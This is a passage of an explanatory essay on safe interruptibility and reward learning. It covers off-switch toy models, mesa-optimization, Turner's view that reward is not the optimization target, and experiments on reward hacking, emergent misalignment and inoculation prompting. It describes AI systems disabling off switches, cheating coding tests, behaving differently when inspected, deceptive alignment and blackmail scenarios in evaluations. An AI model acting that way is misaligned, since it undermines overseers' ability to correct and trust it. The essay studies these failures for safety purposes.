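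*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves convergence for linear Q-learning by adding a target network and a penalty on large weights. The penalty changes the values to which the estimates converge, as does Baird's own repair. The proof of safe interruptibility requires the estimates to converge to the correct values for the uninterrupted task, so anyone who adopts either repair has to prove safe interruptibility again.

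Interruptions can also affect what a network learns through the frequency of updates. Update frequency doesn't change the values that a table's entries converge to, but *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that it does matter with function approximation.

A constructed example shows the effect. Suppose a robot's network cannot tell two corridors apart, so it has one shared estimate for going forward in either of them. Going forward is really worth 44 in corridor A and 20 in corridor B, and turning back is worth 35 in both. If the robot goes forward equally often in each, the shared estimate settles at 32, and the robot learns to turn back. Now suppose that operators often interrupt the robot in corridor B and back it out, so that it goes forward there only once for every four times in corridor A. The shared estimate becomes

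0.8 × 44 + 0.2 × 20 = 39.2

and the robot learns to go forward. The interruptions have changed the policy without appearing in any learning target. A larger network might separate the two corridors, although larger networks produced impossible values more often in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments.

### A situation that training never covered

The theorem for tables assumes that the agent visits every state, which rules out wrong values in situations it never trained on. A network can produce such values, and *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*. Their size depends partly on how much similar data the network had. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) adds that giving more weight to the existing data cannot make up for missing state-action combinations.

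Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge in a small simulated world, then tested them with the bridge moved by one tile. Although the agents could also fall into the lava during training, the average return in the changed world was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. These agents no longer acted competently, so this was not goal misgeneralization.

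The mechanism is visible in a constructed example with only two weights. Let the *advantage* of disabling the off switch be the estimated value of disabling it minus the estimated value of leaving it alone. The robot disables the switch when the advantage is positive. Suppose its network computes the advantage as

w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

where x₁ is always 1, and x₂ is 1 when the warehouse is on night lighting and 0 otherwise. Training has set w₁ to −0.2. The other weight, w₂, started at a random value of 0.5.

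All the training takes place by day, so x₂ is 0 and the advantage is −0.2. The robot leaves the switch alone in every episode. The update to each weight is the learning rate times the error times that weight's input, so the update to w₂ is

α · error · 0 = 0

After a million updates, w₂ is still 0.5. On the first night shift, x₂ becomes 1, the advantage becomes −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3, and the robot disables the switch.

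Interruptions play no part in this. It can happen even if the update rule ignores them perfectly and the robot's estimates are exactly right in every situation it met in training. A second robot whose w₂ happened to start at −0.5 would have an advantage of −0.7 at night and would leave the switch alone. The two robots would behave identically by day.

Better training can repair this fault. If the correct advantage is −0.2 at night too, and daytime episodes keep w₁ fixed, each night-time update at a learning rate of 0.1 reduces w₂ by 10%. After nine updates, w₂ is below 0.2 and the advantage is negative. A penalty on large weights would also work, because it would shrink the unused w₂ towards zero even without night-time data. But zero is still a guess about an untrained input, and it is a good guess here only because the lighting doesn't affect the best route.

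A real network has far more inputs than this, and the engineers may not know which of them stayed constant during training. They can train in more varied warehouses to test the estimates in more situations, but the policy still depends on how the network generalizes outside those situations.

### Training has to stop

The theorem describes a limit that no real training run reaches. A robot with a camera cannot visit every state even once. A black-and-white camera with only 10 × 10 pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different images, or about 10³⁰. A robot that saw a billion new images every second would need about 40 trillion years to see them all.

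This matters less than it seems to in a small table, because the policy depends only on the order of the values. In the warehouse, the corridor is worth 44 without interruptions and the route via the button is worth 38. If both estimates are less than 3 away from the correct values, the robot ranks the two routes correctly, and further training cannot improve that choice. An engineer could use a bound on the error after a given number of steps to decide when to stop. For instance, if the expected square of the largest error in the table is at most 0.09, the probability that any error reaches 3 is at most 0.09 / 9, or 1%.

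Liu and colleagues' tabular result has this form, but it does not cover an interruptible agent as it stands, because it assumes that the agent keeps exploring with at least some fixed probability in every state. Orseau and Armstrong require the agent to obey interruptions with a probability that rises to 1, so the probability of exploring must fall to 0 in any state where an operator always presses the button and the interruption dictates a single action.

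Even with a usable bound, close decisions would need much longer training. If the route by way of the button were worth 43.9, the estimates would have to be accurate to within 0.05 instead of 3. Because the bound is on the squared error, this requirement is 3,600 times as strict. More training and better algorithms can reach this accuracy for a table, but more training helps a network only if its estimates are converging to the right values.

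### No reason to keep the switch

If training has gone perfectly and the robot acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, it has no reason to prevent interruptions, but also no reason to preserve the equipment that makes them possible.

Suppose someone leaves a box worth 10 points on the tile with the button. The route over the button is now worth 50 − 12 + 10 = 48, compared with 44 for the corridor. The robot takes the button route to get the box, and stepping on the tile disables its off switch, but it would take the same route if the button did nothing.

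The robot is just as indifferent to repairing the off switch. If the switch is broken and the robot could mend it on the way by taking two extra steps, mending it would reduce the return from 44 to 42, so the robot drives past. It would also have no reason to tell anyone that the switch is broken.

Better training does not help, because the robot already follows the best policy for its objective. More accurate estimates would only make the robot fetch the box more reliably. The engineers have to change the objective or the surroundings. A penalty of 5 points for disabling the switch would reduce the value of the detour to 43 and keep the robot in the corridor, but a box worth 20 points would outweigh that penalty.

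Leike and colleagues suggest learning the penalty from people instead, by teaching the agent that disabling any kind of interruption mechanism is bad. The agent would then have to recognize the button in the warehouse as such a mechanism. This again raises the question of how a network generalizes, in this case about what counts as an off switch.

### One behaviour, many rewards

A robot that leaves its switch alone might be pursuing any of a large number of objectives. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how large that number is. They study inferring a reward function from data such as an expert's behaviour, and assume unlimited data, so their results describe the most an observer could learn.

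Suppose the observer knows every optimal action in every state. A second reward function R₂ has the same optimal actions as the original one if and only if there is some function Ψ that assigns a number to each state, such that

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γ · Ψ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under the original reward. Ψ gives the values of the states under the new reward. To construct such a reward, one can choose any numbers for Ψ, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that the two sides are equal, and give every other action anything less.

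In a gridworld with 200 states, four actions in each and one optimal action per state, knowing the optimal policy leaves 200 state values to choose freely, plus 600 amounts by which the other actions fall short. That makes 800 numbers, the same as the number of average rewards, since there is one for each action in each state. Perfect knowledge of the policy therefore rules out many reward functions but does not determine any of these numbers.

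Some of the differences are harmless. A reward function could give the robot a bonus for entering a certain state and take back the equivalent amount later without changing the optimal policies in any environment. Other differences matter once the environment changes. For example, a reward function might give the robot 5 points for disabling its off switch. In the usual warehouse, the button route is then worth 43 and the corridor 44, so a robot that starts from its usual place and pursues this reward never touches the button. In a warehouse where going by the button adds only two steps, that route is worth 50 − 8 + 5 = 47, and the robot disables the switch.

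An observer who only watches the robot's usual route cannot rule out this reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy's behaviour leaves the reward effectively unconstrained in states the policy does not visit, except that the policy must not gain by visiting them.

An even stronger result holds for environments that work differently from the training environment. Suppose that a locked cover keeps the robot from pressing the button during training. A reward of 1,000 points for a successful press doesn't affect any policy's return, because no press ever succeeds. If somebody removes the cover, the reward raises the return of any policy that presses the button. The theorem shows that, wherever an action's results differ between two environments, the average reward for that action in the new environment could be anything, even if the observer knows the complete and correct table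 of Q-values. This result relies on rewards that can depend on the state that follows an action.

An observer can learn more about the rewards from a policy that sometimes makes mistakes than from a perfect one if serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, because the frequencies then carry information about the sizes of the rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which two rewards remain indistinguishable in this case. The observer still cannot determine the reward for pressing a covered button. Watching the robot in several different environments, such as one where the button is uncovered, also reduces the ambiguity.

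These results assume that the robot is optimal for some reward, which a trained network may not be. They also assume that the robot does not respond to being watched. In *New paper*, Koen Holtman describes a simulated car factory where this second assumption fails. He programmed the factory's controller to value petrol cars and gave it full knowledge of an inspector who would reprogram it after seeing one. When the inspector looked at every tenth car, the controller built electric cars for both inspections and petrol cars the other 23 times, so the inspector's record was consistent with a controller that values electric cars.

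The safe interruptibility theorems identify the policy that a tabular learner converges to, but not a unique objective behind that policy, however long training runs.

### What the network learned from text

The theorems place no conditions on the starting values because training a table eventually erases their effect. A developer who starts from a pretrained network, one that has already learned to predict large amounts of text, wants that effect to last, because pretraining is useful when what the network learned from the text survives the later training.

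The text used to pretrain a network can include discussions of off switches, descriptions of how operators shut down computers, and stories about machines that resist. The network can therefore contain information about shutdown before anyone has interrupted it. Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from affecting the policy through the agent's own experience and the update rule, but it does not remove information that was in the weights from the beginning.

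In the two-weight example, the 0.5 could come from pretraining. Suppose x₂ is now 1 when the robot's input contains a notice that the operators will shut it down at five o'clock. If no such notice appears during reinforcement learning, w₂ does not change, and the network still has whatever connection it formed between shutdown notices and off switches when the first notice arrives. A complete table would have separate entries for the states with a notice, and training would correct them.

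This argument shows what the theorems leave open, but it is not evidence that any particular model resists shutdown. Text could just as well have given w₂ a negative value. Developers can influence the outcome by training with shutdown notices in the input or by filtering the pretraining text. But a filter would have to remove a great deal, since a network could infer what an off switch does from ordinary writing about machines.

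### Policy gradients and language models

After pretraining, developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, mostly with *policy-gradient* methods. These adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable if higher returns followed it, whereas Q-learning updates an estimate of the action's value. Policy-gradient methods are a form of policy search, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy search is safely interruptible. A year later, Leike and colleagues wrote that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible but can sometimes be made so. They cited Orseau and Armstrong, who had proved this only for Sarsa.

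The warehouse shows the problem with the basic method, which is that interruptions change the behaviour it trains. Let p be the probability that the policy takes the corridor. Without interruptions, the expected return is 44p + 38(1 − p), which rises by 6 as p goes from 0 to 1, so training makes the corridor more likely. Interrupting half of all passages lowers the corridor's average return from 44 to −28. The expected return is then −28p + 38(1 − p), which falls by 66 over the same range, so training pushes the policy towards the button. This agrees with what A2C, a policy-gradient method, did in the off-switch warehouse.

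Similarly, Langlois and Everitt later found that maximizing the real return creates incentives to get around interruptions. They apply this finding to evolution strategies and other "black-box policy search methods", but do not discuss policy gradients by name. However, following a policy gradient computed from the real returns also increases the real return, so we should expect the same incentives unless something corrects for the interruptions.

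One possible correction is to weight each episode by how much more likely it would have been without interruptions. In the warehouse, the robot gets through the corridor on half of all passages, so each of those episodes counts double, and the interrupted ones count for nothing:

0.5 × 2 × 44 = 44

This is the correct value for the uninterrupted task, but the weights grow as the robot becomes more obedient. If an operator presses the button every time and the robot obeys 99% of the interruptions, only one passage in a hundred gets through. That passage gets a weight of 100, which makes the estimate very noisy. If the robot obeys every time, there are no successful passages to weight. A proof for policy gradients would have to deal with this, along with the other conditions for convergence.

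Deleting interrupted episodes can cause the kind of bias that Orseau and Armstrong warned of. If operators mainly stop the episodes that are going badly, the remaining ones make a risky approach look better than it is. Recording each stopped episode as a failure, by contrast, makes the update discourage whatever led up to the stop, including behaviour that made it easy for the operators to intervene.

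The theorems do not apply to the way developers train language models. The update rule is different from the one they assume, and nearly every other assumption fails too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 words. That number is finite, as the theorems require, but a model will never visit more than a tiny fraction of these states, and it uses the same weights for all of them.

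### What unlimited training would leave

If developers could train a network forever on every possible situation, using a method that converges to the correct values, the network would behave like the finite table described at the start. Divergence, finite training and poor generalization to new situations would no longer be problems, and training would have overwritten any harmful behavior from pretraining. A policy-gradient method would still need a correction for interruptions, but that is a question of algorithm design that further proofs might settle.

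The robot would still fetch the box from the tile with the button, because no amount of training on the original reward would give it a reason to keep its off switch working. Its behaviour would also still fit many objectives, but this would matter less because the robot would have been trained in every situation where those objectives could lead to different actions.

Real developers have to rely on generalization, so even if an objective protects the switch, the trained network may not learn it exactly. Holtman considers it an extraordinarily strong assumption that training exactly preserves a carefully constructed indifference. He still expects rewarding corrigible behaviour to make the trained agent more corrigible. He prefers to add the safety layer to the finished agent, where a designer could prove something about the result, but he is unsure whether anyone could do this for a neural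 network.

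## Does a policy trained on a reward come to pursue that reward?

With a finite table and unlimited training, the robot ends up following the best policy for the reward, and in that sense it pursues the reward. Researchers disagree about neural networks. Some expect a network to pursue something that only accompanied the reward in training, some expect it to learn a collection of habits with no single aim, and some expect it to seek reward. What an engineer can conclude from a proof about an update rule depends on which of them is right.

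### An optimizer inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose a system was optimized for from what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible caps for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition depends on the system's internal structure, so two systems could behave identically even if only one is an optimizer.

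Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible settings of the weights. The network it finds may also be an optimizer, for instance if it predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer* and such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below". The *base objective* is what training selects for, usually the expected return. The *mesa-objective* is what the network's own search optimizes for, and no engineer writes it down. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and *outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the designers want.

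The safe interruptibility theorem for Q-learning doesn't rule out such networks. TreeQN, a Q-learning agent, computes its values by searching a tree of predicted future situations. Its designers built the search in, but Hubinger and colleagues think an ordinary Q-network with enough capacity could learn something similar by itself.

A mesa-optimizer can do well in training with the wrong objective. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and in its training mazes every door is red and nothing else is. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective would navigate to the furniture just as skilfully. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in all other situations.

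This can happen in several ways. In *proxy alignment*, the network pursues something correlated with the reward. For example, a cleaning robot might have the objective of sweeping dusty floors as often as possible. It cleans well in training, but given the chance, it scatters the dust so that it can sweep again. In *approximate alignment*, the network's objective is close to the reward but contains errors, because the network cannot represent the reward exactly. In *deceptive alignment*, the most worrying case, the network has learned what the base objective is and scores well on it only as a means to some other end, perhaps because a poor score would lead training to change the network's own objective.

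Training selects networks by their outputs, so it cannot distinguish between these networks as long as they produce the same outputs. A proxy may also take less computation. For example, a robot that heads for the loading door does not need a model of how its engineers award points.

Hubinger and colleagues think that image classifiers are generally not mesa-optimizers, and they describe the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood. They warn that if one does arise, safety properties of the base optimizer may not transfer to it.

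For safe interruptibility, some of the protection would transfer. Suppose that the warehouse robot's Q-network contains a planner that takes the off switch into account. It predicts a return of −28 for the corridor, but Q-learning trains the network towards 44, the value without interruptions. The prediction is 72 points below the training target, so training will push the planner to leave the switch out of its calculations. The theorem does not cover a new warehouse where operators stop the robot by radio and no update has corrected the planner's prediction. The planner may leave the radio out of its calculations, as it learned to do with the switch, or it may count a radio signal as a delay and plan around it.

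### Reward as a cause of updates

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has objected since 2022 to the assumption that a trained agent aims for reward. He sums up his view, which he developed with Quintin Pope, as "reward is not the optimization target". In the discussion of *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025), he describes reward as a chisel that carves circuits into the policy by strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. He thinks engineers should treat reward as a schedule of reinforcement, not as a statement of a goal.

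The formula for a simple policy-gradient method shows what he means. After an episode with return G, the method changes the network's weights, for each action a that the agent took in a state s, by

α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the learning rate, and the last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. The return G only scales the step, and reverses it if G is negative. The network need not receive G as an input. After a return of 44, the robot becomes more likely to repeat the moves that took it to the goal tile, and the parts of the network that produced those moves become stronger. Those parts may respond to the tile, the door beside it or the shortest path, and the return is 44 in each case.

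How much an agent explores strongly affects whether it comes to pursue reward. Suppose a computer terminal in the warehouse office can add 1,000 points to the robot's return. A tabular Q-learner that meets the assumptions of the convergence theorem eventually tries every action in every state, including using the terminal. The high value then spreads back through the table, so the robot necessarily becomes a reward-seeker and drives to the office from wherever it is.

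Suppose a robot trained with policy gradients has a one-in-a-billion chance of using the terminal in any episode. Over a million episodes, the chance that it ever uses the terminal is about 0.1%. If it never does, the 1,000 points have no effect on its weights. The robot might later work out what the terminal does, but its training has strengthened driving to tiles, and on Turner's account that gives it no particular reason to want points. He counts an agent as a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

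### Planners, selection and an old idea

Some critics point out that this argument depends on the algorithm, and Turner later limited it to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a learned model. A different kind of robot might learn to predict reward, use the prediction to score several candidate plans, and carry out the best one. Once its predictor is accurate enough to forecast 1,000 points for using the terminal, the robot will drive to the office to use it, even if it has never used it before. Q-learning is an intermediate case. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted return, so every choice depends partly on a prediction of reward. But even a planner pursues only the reward it predicts, and that prediction may be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

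Another reply is that training selects for reward whether or not the network initially pursues it. Suppose a model writes programs and earns a point whenever a program passes its tests. If it would pass 80% of the time by always trying to solve the problem, and 95% of the time by solving what it can and cheating on the rest, the updates favour cheating. The goal of completing the task is stable under training only if the reward matches the task in every case that comes up in training, and real rewards rarely do. Developers add to this pressure because they would replace a training method that failed to produce policies that obtain high reward.

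*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) takes the view that a policy maximizes its reward, as it is trained to do. Developers now often combine an automatic checker with a learned model of what people approve of and a monitor that reads the policy's reasoning. On this view, the reward is their combined output, and the problem is that it differs from what developers wanted to reward.

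The selection argument is convincing about behaviour on tasks like those in training, but less so about the aim behind that behaviour, because a model that doesn't represent reward in any form can still cheat whenever it is stuck. A habit of special-casing tests and a desire for points would both lead to the 95%. They would lead to different behaviour if the model found a way to get the points without writing a program.

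Others accept much of the argument but dispute that it was new or that it supports so strong a conclusion. Hubinger and colleagues had already written in 2019 that a network's objective can differ from the one used to train it. Oliver Daniels similarly complained under Azarbal and colleagues' post that researchers had long discussed policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. The weaker claim that a trained agent won't *necessarily* seek reward would have met less resistance.

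If Turner is right, the limit that a convergence theorem describes matters much less, because real agents never explore enough to reach it. But part of the safe interruptibility result does not depend on the limit. Q-learning's target leaves out the interruption in every update, including the earliest, so the interruption itself does not strengthen a tendency to take the detour. This does not establish which tendencies the updates do strengthen.

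If the policy does pursue reward, a proof about the objective in the limit is much more informative. We can then use Langlois and Everitt's table of objectives to predict which policies will work around an off switch and which will ignore it. But a reward-seeking robot that ignores interruptions would still drive to the terminal in the office.

### Honest answers that increased cheating

Turner suggested an experiment to test whether correct rewards are enough. Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by special-casing the wrong one, that is, treating it as an exception, which they counted as a hack. They added a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. With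 this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time.

To remove the hacks, they then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and filtered the result with another language model. Inspecting the data by hand turned up two or three hacks that the filter had missed. The 146 remaining examples all ended in an honest program. The researchers used them to *fine-tune* the model, which means training an already trained model further on a small set of examples. One version kept the system prompt that had encouraged hacking in each example, and the other, called *re-contextualized* training, removed it.

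With the original prompt, training reduced hacking on new problems of the same kind, but without the prompt, it increased hacking well above the untrained model's rate. The answers and the kind of problem were the same in both versions.

The favoured explanation is that the model learned from the reasoning before each program. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. The labels for the final programs were perfect, but the training data also included these traces. A model trained to produce such reasoning without being asked to care about tests learns to think about tests more often.

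The result is less general than the title suggests. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples, re-contextualized training increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot before this training. It still led to more hacking in every model than training with the original prompt did. Several readers asked for a version trained on the programs without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples, instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat.

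Turner thinks the outcome supports his view, because training reinforced the reasons behind the answers as well as the answers themselves. One commenter objected that the experiment shows that training on written reasoning makes the model write such reasoning more often, but not that it strengthens the internal computation that originally produced the text. The weights may change in whatever way most easily makes the same words more likely.

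### Asking for the unwanted behaviour in training

In 2025, two teams independently tried the reverse, a method called *inoculation prompting*. They left the bad examples in the training data but added an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, then tested the model without that instruction.

In the simplest case, from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example and left the answers unchanged, the model replied in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. Adding an instruction about capitals instead, again with the same answers, produced a model that often replied in Spanish but without the capitals.

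They explain this by how unlikely the answer is for the model. In standard training, the push on the score of the correct next word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose the model would start a reply in Spanish with a probability of 0.01, and the instruction raises this to 0.98. The push towards Spanish then falls from 0.99 to 0.02. The instruction doesn't make capitals any more likely, so the model still has to learn those from the examples.

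The same team then studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They used separate sets of examples for insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art and music. A single sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the broader misalignment for all three. The inoculated models nevertheless kept the narrow habits they had been trained on, even without the sentence.

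The prompt's wording matters. In the insecure-code case, a prompt describing the model's code as often containing a subtle error worked, but a nearly identical placebo prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four settings, generally with five or more training runs for each condition. In one setting, Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, was trained on programs that all cheated by returning the visible test's expected value. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned correct syntax and to follow instructions. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

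According to Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Riché and Warncke attribute part of inoculation's effect to the mere presence of a fixed prompt in training, whatever its content. The model may tie everything it learns to that prompt. But unrelated and placebo prompts worked poorly, so this confound cannot explain the whole effect.

Both teams kept the answers the same but changed the text in front of them, so the model learned a different relation between request and answer. The data look nearly identical to an engineer, but the update rule is applied to different examples. An analysis that describes the training data only by its answers would miss the cause of the difference.

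### The same reward in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on fixed examples involves no reward, so reinforcement learning experiments address this section's question more directly. Jose and Stastny (2026) ran such experiments with published code in *Shallow Beliefs*, aiming to replicate a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that models that learned to cheat in coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, and that an inoculation prompt prevented much of this.

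Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and the system prompt hinted at both tricks. To measure misalignment, they averaged ten scores, including one from a scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and one from a scenario where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

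Only the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on this measure. In a second set of runs, the prompt included the statement that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never did.

Both sets of runs used the same environment, reward and starting weights, but different prompts. The models also learned from different answers, because a model in reinforcement learning generates its own training data. For example, Jose and Stastny point out that an inoculation prompt can speed up cheating. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of changing the prompt, including its effect on what the model tries.

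Jose and Stastny's other comparison changes the starting weights but not the training prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents, totalling about 200 million tokens (word fragments), that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favourably, kept that opinion under hostile questioning and rated its own cheating more positively. They hoped it would now learn to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways.

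The document-trained model became more misaligned instead. The four runs that started from it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five that started from the original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so the probability that these four would all score highest by chance is 1/126, or 0.008. Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because training on the documents had already raised the score in the blackmail scenario. The difference is still significant without that scenario (p = 0.016).

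Reward hackers in both groups were cheating nearly 100% of the time by the end, so they were about equally good at obtaining the reward. Further training with GRPO, the method used here, need not remove the influence of the starting point, although a tabular theorem would suggest that it does. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all the answers earn full reward, none is above average, so the updates almost stop and the model keeps whatever other dispositions it has at that point.

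This counts against the idea that a policy's reward determines its disposition. It doesn't refute the claim that the models maximize reward on the training problems, where they do very well. The training reward had never applied to the behaviour the researchers observed in the blackmail and framing scenarios.

It is unclear how well inoculation works in reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues, whose misalignment tests Jose and Stastny adapted, found no measurable benefit in the models they trained. According to Africa and Holmes, Wong and colleagues found only partial protection against reward hacking. Africa and Holmes also report that Anthropic nevertheless used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure against misaligned generalization in Claude Mythos Preview.

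### Dispositions that depend on the prompt

A model that looks well behaved after inoculation may still have the unwanted disposition. Tan and colleagues noticed that a model inoculated while learning to write insecure code could become broadly misaligned again when they gave it the system prompt "You write secure code". This prompt resembles the ones used in training, even though it describes the opposite behavior.

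In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically. In one experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in varying proportions. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the request look a little like the coding examples. At 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's answers were now misaligned.

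They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was for a fish dish that contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry.

Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code didn't remove the effect. Inoculation didn't remove it either, and some innocent prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt triggered it. The effect was weaker when the model learned from its own answers or when the examples included reasoning. Both are typical of the reinforcement learning that companies use, so inoculation may work better in practice than it did in these experiments. Dubiński and colleagues also stress that all three measures reduced misbehaviour overall, even when the triggers were present.

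Africa and Holmes compared two training procedures that differ even less. Both used the same mixture of bad and clean examples, but one labelled the bad examples with an English instruction and the other with a new token. The researchers first taught the model the token's meaning while keeping all its other weights frozen, and they deleted the token before deployment so that no user could type it. The table covers a task in which the bad examples cheat by hard-coding test answers, and it gives the percentage of solutions to new problems that were hard-coded. In the last three columns, a user has typed the English instruction or something close to it.

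| Model | Ordinary prompts, English label | Ordinary prompts, new token | Instruction typed, English label | Instruction typed, new token | Instruction typed, before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.3 | 4.4 | 72.9 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.7 | 5.4 | 79.7 | 73.7 | 96.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 5.6 | 5.6 | 72.5 | 10.4 | 40.1 |

Under ordinary prompts, the two versions of each model behave almost identically. When a user asks for the cheat, the two versions of Qwen behave very differently, as do the two versions of OLMo. Gemma nearly always complied with such requests before any training, and it still mostly complies after either procedure.

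Africa and Holmes conclude that the new token hides the bad behaviour instead of removing it, based on the models' internal activations and on control tokens. With access to the weights, they also searched for system prompts that would bring the misbehaviour back, and found them for Gemma and OLMo but not for Qwen. The method failed for two other faults, sycophancy and harassment.

### How predictable are these effects?

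These experiments can also support a more optimistic conclusion, that dispositions depend on things developers can control rather than on accidents of training. A single sentence removed Spanish and left capitals, and a sentence about malice suppressed misalignment from three quite different datasets. In the capitals experiment, it was even possible to create an inoculation prompt. After a model was taught that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. An equivalent prompt for capitals, "You are Alice", had a weaker effect.

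Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour in the original model, the better it tends to work as an inoculation. Developers can apply this rule of thumb before training. The correlation was 0.90 for a task with a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for harassment, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and reward hacking in Mixtral, another open model. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation between instructions (0.57² ≈ 0.32), so a developer could use it to discard poor candidates but not to predict how well a particular one will work.

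In one case the rule failed completely. None of the prompts made the original Qwen-2-7B cheat, yet they still inoculated it. This is evidence against the explanation based on surprise, unless the prompts raised the probability of cheating too little to show up in the model's answers. Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. For sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

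Synthetic documents had predictable effects in one of the two cases that Jose and Stastny tried. They wrote about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents and then taught to cheat judged actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Teaching a model to cheat without first training it on the documents had no such effect. In the other case, a developer who relied on interviews with a model that had learned to approve of reward hacking would have wrongly expected training to leave it less misaligned than the original. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but are less able to override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model learns from ordinary text. They tested this on one model in one environment.

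## How does a correct reward produce a policy with the wrong goal?

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin while dodging monsters and other obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a version where the coin always lay at the right end (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). An agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

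The language models that learned to cheat on coding problems exploited faulty tests, but the reward in CoinRun was correct. The designers wanted an agent that collects coins, and they rewarded it for exactly that.

### When a failure counts as goal misgeneralization

A policy can fail in a new situation for several reasons, and the warehouse robot can illustrate three of them.

| Failure | What the robot does in a new warehouse | Return on the training reward |
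|---|---|---|
| Loss of competence | Bumps into the same wall until the episode ends | Low |
| Wrong reward | Drives to the office terminal that adds 1,000 points | High |
| Goal misgeneralization | Drives skilfully to the loading door, although the goal tile is now elsewhere | Low |

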